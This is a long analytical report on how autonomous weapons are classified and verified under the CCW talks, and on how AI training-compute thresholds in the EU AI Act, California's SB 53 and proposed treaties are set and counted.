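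The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to a preset area and circles there, comparing each radar signal it detects with a library of known hostile systems. When it finds a match, it dives at the radar. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a LAWS, because people chose only the type of radar to attack.

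The case is less clear if intelligence officers have located three radars of this type in a valley, listed them and sent a Harpy to destroy one. They have determined a group, much like the formation in the chair's example, but the Harpy will treat a fourth radar that arrived overnight like the other three. An assessor who gives weight to the list would exclude the system, while one who gives weight to the weapon's instructions, which contain only a type and an area, would include it. The answer therefore depends on whether planners wrote a list, which changes neither the software nor the flight.

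The marked target raises the opposite problem, since the operator clearly chooses the target but that choice may not last. An operator watching video from a drone marks a truck, and the drone homes in on it even if jamming then cuts the radio link. The characterization does not cover the drone as long as it keeps to that truck. But the truck might pass behind a building while a similar one comes out on the other side. If the software abandons the attack when it loses the target, the choice stays with the operator. If it attacks the best available match, the software has chosen a target itself. Assessors who judge by the attack as planned would still exclude the drone, while those who judge by capability would include it.

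The issue arises in practice with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. In standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. According to the manufacturer, the user decides through its own policy and rules of engagement what a bomb may do when it cannot find that target. The company has described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future addition. Sari concludes that the design does not permanently fix the boundary between the operator's role and the machine's, and that the operator can move it.

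Assessors might also dispute whether marking a target counts as "determining" it, since paragraph 25 sets no minimum time or attention for doing so. The software may outline several vehicles and leave the operator to tap one. Sari observes that targeting software in general can reduce a person's decision to confirming what the machine proposes. A drone that cannot attack without the tap is probably outside the characterization anyway, because a human being has intervened, but a drone with a setting that makes the tap optional is capable of attacking without it.

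### A network that changes between strikes

The weapon is easy to identify in the first four cases but hard to identify in a network. Suppose that on Monday a ground radar detects a vehicle, software at a headquarters matches it to a profile, an officer approves the strike and a rocket battery fires. On Tuesday the same software receives images from a drone and passes the target directly to a different battery, which fires without human approval. The two strikes used the same software but different sensors and batteries.

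Sari had this kind of shifting combination in mind in the post on EJIL: Talk!. An assessor who takes each strike separately would find a LAWS only on Tuesday. One who considers what the network can do would find a LAWS on both days, since the parts used on Monday could have run without the officer.

"Capable of" widens the scope further. Sari points out that, read literally, it could cover individual sensors and processors simply because they can contribute to finding and attacking a target. Monday's radar would then count as part of a weapon, although it has never fired at anything. Sari does not think such a wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but doubts that the delegations intended it. A stricter assessor could reply that paragraph 25 describes a combination and that a radar alone is not one. This seems the better reading, but it leaves open how many of the possible combinations a state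 has to examine.

The officer's role also matters. Sari does not count military software that recommends targets as a weapon, because at least one human decision separates its output from any use of force. Project Maven, a US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, works this way. Connecting such software directly to a launcher would remove that separation. Assessors could also differ over whether an officer who approves a list of forty targets in the morning is still "operating the system" when it attacks the last one that afternoon.

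### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

The assessors in these cases disagree even though they know all the facts. An outsider would first have to discover those facts, and the decisive ones are often in software.

Two drones from one production line could each have a camera, a processor that can recognise vehicles, a radio and a warhead. One drone's software waits for an operator's command before it attacks, but an engineer has switched off this requirement in the other. An inspector who took both apart would find the same components. The inspector could tell from the radio that a human could take part in the decision to attack, but not whether the drone needs a human's command.

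A weapon's hardware provides some evidence. If it has no receiver, nobody can intervene after launch, and if it has no sensor, it cannot look for targets. But a missile fired at one chosen tank may also have a seeker and no receiver, so this evidence does not separate the permitted weapon from the restricted one. A strike under heavy jamming does not separate them either, since a drone can finish an attack on a marked target after losing contact with its operator.

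A demonstration would show only how the weapon behaves with the software installed that day. An expert could learn more from the source code, but only if the weapons in the field run the same version, and soldiers could load a different one after the inspectors left. If a system has learned to recognise targets from examples, much of its behaviour depends not on the code but on the training data and the numbers that training produced.

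This weakens one advantage of judging a weapon by its capability, that other states can sometimes observe it. States that have not seen a drone choose its own target cannot conclude that it is unable to. They would also have to know how much change the word "capable" allows. It is reasonable to call a drone capable if altering one setting would make it autonomous, but not if the change would take a new recognition model and six months of testing. Paragraph 25 gives no guidance on an ordinary software update, which falls between these two cases.

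### What records could prove

Records made during an operation are better evidence. To answer the five questions, an investigator would want to know which sensors and launchers were connected, which software version and settings they used, and what target profile and search area the crew had loaded. The log should also show what the sensors detected and when the system selected a target. To prove an operator's decision, the records would need to show who made it, what that person could see, and whether the command came before or after the system selected the target.

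Armies already produce some of this. For attacks planned in advance, NATO staff compile a folder on each target, check the intelligence behind it and have its legality reviewed. Sari describes how approved targets then move through a series of formal lists. An entry on one of these lists for a particular radar would be good evidence that people had determined the target. For targets that appear during an operation, staff use shorter procedures and may record less detail. Commanders are also most likely to send a weapon to search an area when attacking these targets.

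All these records belong to the state under suspicion, which will want to keep them secret and could alter them. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a solution to both problems in a 2013 working paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. A state would record each engagement, including the information shown to the operator and the operator's actions, and keep the file itself. It would give an international body only a hash of the file, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing the file later would change the hash. If another state questioned an attack, the state responsible would disclose that one record, and inspectors would recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited string.

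This approach is attractive because a state reveals nothing about the great majority of its operations. The state also has to commit to a record before it knows which attacks others will question, so it could not write a suitable one after a complaint. But a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since the deposit, not that the file was true. A state could stage an operator's decision, or make no deposit and deny that the attack was its own. A munition that destroys itself also destroys anything it recorded after losing contact.

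The scheme also suits a rule about use better than a rule about capability. Genuine records of human decisions would show that people had chosen the targets in the recorded attacks, but no number of them would show that the weapons were unable to choose targets themselves.

In a 2017 article in *Survival*, Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer again proposed examining records after the event. Governments have not adopted the idea. The July 2026 draft of the GGE's report did include requirements for traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Meeting them would presumably require logs of some kind, but a requirement to keep logs does not give anyone outside the armed forces a right to read them.

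### Turkey's statement and the checks in the CCW

Turkey put its position on record on 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, and that the text should not affect states' legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Turkey also understood the report's paragraph on legal reviews to mean that each state conducts them according to its own obligations, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

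This is one government's interpretation and does not bind the others. Still, Turkey named code and training data, the two things an inspector would most need to judge what a weapon can do before anyone uses it. It did not mention engagement records, so a scheme like Gubrud and Altmann's would not conflict with the statement's literal wording. But a government that guards its code so carefully may be no more willing to share its combat logs.

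The talks had not produced an inspection regime for Turkey to block. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should review the legality of their own weapons, and repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapons identify, select and engage targets. That would cover switching off the requirement in the drone, but the state that made the change would also review it. The draft encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrecy. States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law.

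The CCW itself adds little, since it has no inspectors and no body with the power to rule that a party has broken its obligations. Its amended protocol on mines requires parties to report annually, to prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction, and to consult one another about problems. In 2006 the parties set up a compliance mechanism for the whole convention, with national reports, consultations and a pool of experts to assist. A government that suspected another of using a prohibited autonomous weapon could raise the matter through these channels, but it could not demand to see the weapon or its records.

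### Limits on duration, area and number of engagements

The December draft also contained limits closer to a numerical threshold. It said states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Another measure would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. These limits address the weakness in the exclusion for chosen targets, which is that an operator's knowledge becomes outdated as the weapon travels or waits.

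The draft gave no figures for any of them. In August the ICRC asked for two further restrictions, also without figures. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a provision, missing from the July draft, that limited the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying ordinary passengers by the afternoon.

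It is less certain whether the limits survived the last week. In its paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the detail in paragraph 36 of the July draft, which still had four subparagraphs of practical measures for human control. Turkey's statement of 4 September refers to the last of the four, which Turkey took to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how states exercise control and human judgement. A list of measures therefore seems to have survived, but neither speaker mentioned duration, area or number of engagements, so their remarks do not establish that the list still included those limits. Press reports suggest losses but do not settle the matter. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) reported that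 the UN had defined the weapons but diluted control over them, and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, reported that wording on human control and protection had dropped out.

American policy has a similar limit, also without figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a system must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The permitted time may therefore vary by mission, for example from ten minutes to two hours.

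Fixed figures would make classification easier, because a weapon that searches for three hours clearly exceeds a two-hour limit. Whether they would help outside inspectors depends on the limit chosen. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours. If a treaty allowed three, inspectors could confirm from the fuel and engine that it physically could not exceed the limit, without examining its software. If the treaty allowed one hour, the Harpy could comply only with a software timer, and inspectors would again have to check its settings.

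A limit on area has a similar weakness. Other states can often see where a munition struck, but they cannot tell whether it stayed inside the permitted area unless they know the area's boundaries. No army will announce those beforehand. An army could, however, deposit a hash of the coordinates before launch, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, and reveal the coordinates if someone complained.

Even counting engagements, which looks simplest, would require negotiators to decide what to count. The American missile with six submunitions might count as one engagement or six. A munition that destroys itself can never make more than one engagement, so a limit per weapon would not restrain an army that launched fifty of them at once. A limit for the whole operation would restrain that army if the parties could agree where one operation ends and the next begins.

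Any single figure would also suit some places poorly. Ten minutes may be too long beside a crowded market, while several hours may be harmless over open sea. A treaty could instead require commanders to set figures for each mission and record them before launch. An investigator would only have to compare the recorded limit with the weapon's log, though both would come from the army under investigation.

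## Which compute thresholds exist and what crossing them does

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI have set numerical thresholds, unlike the negotiators in Geneva, who never put figures on their limits for duration and area. So far, crossing these thresholds only triggers duties such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan.

| Rule | Training compute above | Main effect | Who can change the figure |
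|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | The model probably counts as general-purpose, so its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data | The European Commission, by revising the guidelines |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model presumably poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | The Commission, by a delegated act |
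| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model", which brings duties of transparency and incident reporting | The state legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report to the federal government | The president, who revoked the order in 2025 |

### The American figure of 10²⁶

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a threshold since, although bills on the most advanced models were pending in December 2026.

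California wrote the same number into Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country and notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

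"Large frontier developers", which the legislative tracker BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenues over $500 million, must publish a framework. The revenue threshold is easier to check than the compute threshold because auditors already examine companies' accounts, but it leaves out a young company that trains a very large model with investors' money. Legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

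New York's RAISE Act, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a revenue condition of $500 million, takes effect at the start of 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

California's definition of a frontier model includes the compute threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not one, however capable it is. The definition also has criteria stated in words. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the developer must have designed the model for "generality of output", and the model must be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Few people would dispute that a leading chatbot meets these criteria, but some might disagree about a very large model that only predicts the weather.

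### The two European figures

The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most capable ones. The rules apply to a model's "provider", wherever it is based. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

The Act sets no compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* says developers typically use this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

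The draft guidelines used 10²² FLOP and called the test a "rebuttable presumption". The final version calls it "an indicative criterion", according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even above the threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields, and a model below it can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

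Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The Act itself sets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Open-source models in this class lose their usual exemption from some of the paperwork.

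Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

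### Judgement on both sides of the line

The European compute threshold is only a way to identify high impact capabilities, which the Commission's FAQ describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can therefore accept the compute count and still dispute the classification.

Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider is notified of the decision. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from when the model crossed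 the threshold.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using outdated methods, and the model is much weaker than the leading ones. Nobody disputes the figure, but the company argues that the model is not among the most advanced. Commission staff then have to decide which abilities matter and how close to the leading models it must be to count. In doing so, they apply a standard, as magistrates do when they decide what a careful driver would have done.

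A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can also end up in the class. Under the basic test in Article 51, a model with high impact capabilities belongs there whatever its training compute, and its provider must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it finds that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute among them. The European Commission adds that, for models used in AI agents, the level of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

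The compute threshold mainly determines who has to make the case. A provider whose model is above it must notify the Commission, and the duties apply unless the provider persuades the Commission to lift them. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to notice it and justify designating it, unless the provider itself concludes that the model is among the most capable. This helps a regulator with limited staff. The Geneva text has no equivalent, since no state has to notify anyone that a new weapon looks autonomous, and paragraph 25 does not place the burden of proof on either side.

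### How the figures were chosen, and the argument over raising one

The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP "to capture the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk that year. The American threshold is ten times higher. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, the largest training runs would take about 20 months to grow tenfold. The two thresholds therefore reflect different decisions about how soon the rules should apply.

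By the time the Commission could enforce its rules, the European compute threshold had come to cover more than a handful of companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

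In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the compute threshold at 10²⁵, as the consolidated text of 27 July shows. The technology lobby group CCIA had complained that the proposal missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under powers the Act gives it. According to an internal document summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities, and work on the criteria for designation was postponed.

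Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it gives better algorithms as a possible reason for a change. That example could support a change in either direction. The threshold has to rise as models grow if its purpose is to pick out the most advanced ones, but it has to fall if the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. France and Germany wanted it to rise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a ban at the same figure, predicts that regulators would have to lower it and suggests doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

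### Where proposed bans would start

No government has prohibited training above a certain amount of compute, but researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference that equals about five years of growth in training compute at the rate Heim and Koessler reported.

The lowest limit is in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous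 model, and they chose a cautious limit because they think one that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time a treaty came into force.

That limit is below the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under their draft, nobody could train another model with that much compute, although people could keep using existing ones. In the EU, the same training run would be too small to create a presumption of systemic risk.

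The two plans that combine licensing with a ban, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti and Akash Wasil had earlier recommended a moratorium at 10²⁴ FLOP in *Taking control* (2023), arguing that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Growth in training compute explains little of this thousandfold increase, since at a fourfold annual rate the largest runs would have grown only about eightfold in a year and a half.

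The two plans also limit how fast a computing cluster may run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti's limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Aguirre's is 10²⁰. A cluster running at Miotti's limit would need more than three years to reach the prohibited 10²⁷ FLOP, while one running at Aguirre's would need less than four months. Inspectors would therefore have much less time under Aguirre's plan to catch someone breaking the same training ban.

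A limit can also allow exceptions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several that would let a single international laboratory train models that nobody else may. Miotti and Wasil's plan would allow this above 10²⁴ FLOP. In Bilge's, the laboratory takes over at 10²³ FLOP, and development stops above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety measures exist. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give no number and would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold, which someone would still have to define.

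The drafters disagree about how dangerous current models are, how fast algorithms will improve and how much useful AI is worth giving up for safety. They can state the result of that disagreement precisely as a number, but the number does not help settle it. Compromising on a number is easier than compromising on wording was in Geneva, where nobody could find a midpoint between "specific group of targets" and "group of specific targets". But the parties would have little reason to stay at a compromise of, say, 10²⁵·⁵. By Schelling's reasoning, a government that had agreed to one power of ten could expect pressure to accept the next.

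### Armies, laboratories and states

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has duties as the provider of the public version. A defence ministry that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP for its own use would not have put it on the market, and the Act also leaves national security to the member states.

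The European rule therefore doesn't cover software that selects a drone's targets if only armed forces use it. Such software would probably fall below the threshold anyway, since a model small enough to run on a drone is unlikely to need close to 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

The Act also exempts models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. But a company that keeps a finished model to itself may still be covered, because the European Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

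All the thresholds in force apply to developers that a government can fine or shut out of its market. The proposed bans would also have to bind governments, including ones that both want a larger model for their armed forces and control the data centres, records and officials who would report a violation. No state has yet accepted a limit on its own training compute, so no threshold has been tested against a state that wanted to break it.

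## Counting the FLOP of a training run

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run, when it has already planned the work and set aside the chips. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission. If it is below, the provider keeps a running total during training and for as long as it continues to develop the model. California's SB 53, in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10²⁶ operations, so it too can apply before the developer reaches the threshold.

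The officer can work from the design of the model or from the chips that train it.

### Counting from the model

The formula based on the model's design is short:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model makes a prediction, called the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

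Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold. The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens within a passage, which grows with the passage's length. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cite a more detailed calculation for Llama that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent more. The difference is small because only about 5 per cent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues would use a more detailed formula for a model trained mainly on texts that long.

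The European Commission offers the short formula for some "large" models in which every token uses every parameter. Almost every model counts as large under its test, which requires the number of parameters to be much greater than a twelfth of the number of tokens the model takes in at once. A model with a billion parameters would have to take in about 12 billion tokens at once to fail.

The officer also has to count a token in D every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Entering the size of the dataset instead would make the result 164 times too small.

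### Counting from the chips

The other formula needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak:

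10,000 × 7,776,000 s × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company can read N and L from its records and H from a datasheet, but it has to measure U. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of the peak. Over 90 days, the same cluster would perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 20 per cent and 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 60 per cent.

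The word "utilisation" can also be misread. Monitoring software often uses it for the share of time a chip was doing anything, which may be close to 100 per cent even when the chip achieves only 40 per cent of its peak speed. An officer who entered the first figure instead of the second would more than double the FLOP count. The Commission's request for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" does not rule out this mistake, although its examples assume 50 per cent.

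An officer with both kinds of information can use one formula to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak performance, these chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If records showed that the chips ran for four months, either they were much less efficient than assumed or the company used them for something that the first formula leaves out.

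For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by an average factor of 1.4. They proposed that providers report both results and that the regulator average them. The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

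Suppose that one method gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10²⁵. An officer who trusts the lower figure will conclude that the company has no duty to notify, while one who trusts the higher figure will notify. Taking the proposed average would settle this case only after someone decided which mean to use. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text, which comes to 1.006 × 10²⁵ and is above the threshold, but the harmonic mean in their annex, which comes to 9.92 × 10²⁴ and is below it.

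### Which operations count

Before using either formula, the officer has to decide which computation counts as part of the model's training. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission wants providers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It considers a complete list impossible because training methods change so fast, and instead gives examples of what to include and leave out. For the lower threshold of 10²³, providers count only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters.

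California's legislators wrote a much shorter rule. The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The legislators did not prescribe a method of counting or a margin of error.

| Item | Commission's guidelines, for the 10²⁵ threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that a given token does not use | Outside the count, because they perform no operations | Same |
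| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | No discount, and integer operations count too |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Outside the count | No rule |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Outside the count if only people learned from them | No explicit rule |
| Synthetic data (training data that a model has generated) | Generation counts, unless the data is public | No rule |
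| Reinforcement learning | No rule by name, but changes to parameters count | Counts, without further detail |
| Merged models | The training of every model merged counts | No rule |
| Distilled models (trained to imitate a larger one) | The larger model's training is outside the count | No rule |
| Later changes by the same developer | Count | Count if material |

Some of these choices have a large effect on the count but a clear answer. Many large models divide their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Such a model might have a trillion parameters, with 200 billion active for any one token, and be trained on 8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting all of them gives 4.8 × 10²⁵. Both laws set their thresholds in operations, so the lower figure is correct. An officer could still arrive at the higher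 one by using the Commission's short formula, which is for models without experts and therefore defines P as the total number of parameters.

Chips can also calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Since the Commission counts all operations equally, a developer cannot lower its total by using shorter numbers. But an officer who counts from the chips has to enter the peak speed for the format that the run used, and taking the wrong speed from the datasheet could double or halve the result. If a company cannot separate the formats in a mixed run, Erben and colleagues would enter the speed for the shortest one, which tends to overestimate the total.

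Training with whole numbers could cause more trouble, because California counts "integer or floating-point operations" but the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. A developer that trained mostly with whole numbers could argue that most of its arithmetic does not count toward the EU threshold. Researchers have already built experimental language models that replace most multiplications with simpler operations. For one such design, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16. However, they derived that figure from energy use, which seems inconsistent with counting all operations equally, since an addition needs less energy than a multiplication but is still one operation.

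The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, an increase of a third. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations, so an officer who counts from the chips must measure U without them. In California, an officer who read "quantity of computing power" literally might include them, and a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations would then count as 1.07 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold.

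The European Commission excludes computation that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". Small experiments to find a good training recipe therefore do not count, and neither do tests of the finished model. California's phrase "the original training run", in the singular, suggests the same. The principle is harder to apply when a run fails in its third month and engineers resume from a copy of the model saved in the second. The abandoned weeks did not affect the final parameters, so the Commission's principle suggests excluding their computation, but someone has to subtract it because the chips' records will include it.

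### Data that a model has generated

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. But developers may throw away much of what they generate. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and requires it to count all 100. If the model that generates the data is as large as the one in training, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on.

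Providers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because that data might be indistinguishable from other public data. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical text and report different totals, if one found the text online and the other generated it privately. Read literally, the rule also lets a developer reduce its total by publishing the data it generated.

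The Commission treats private data the same whether a developer generated it or bought it. A buyer may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller discarded, so it will have to guess part of its count. Erben and colleagues would exclude all synthetic data that other developers could reuse, arguing that it is not tied to one model and that auditors struggle to recognise it in a dataset. But they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which left the Commission little room to follow their advice.

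SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and generating it is arguably not part of a "training run". If a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 10²⁵ for generating private data, its total under the European rules is 1.05 × 10²⁶. In California, it could report 9.5 × 10²⁵ and conclude that it has not trained a frontier model.

### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training is the main training run, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then refine the model in further stages, known as post-training. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. All three steps use compute.

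The European Commission does not mention reinforcement learning in its annex on counting. The adjustments clearly count, because they change the model's parameters. The attempts probably count too, since they are private, model-generated data that contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes the training of the models that score the attempts, but it does not explain whether to count the operations they perform while scoring. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but does not divide it into parts.

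Almost all of the total can depend on these details. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the parameter adjustments would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the program generated the games using its own abilities at the time, and those games would have been much less useful for training a different program.

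Post-training has usually taken far less compute than pre-training for language models. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama's fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, they put the post-training share at about 20 per cent. They had no comparable figures for other reasoning models, because only DeepSeek had published details of how it trained one. They add that they would probably not have anticipated this shift a year earlier.

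### Models made from other models

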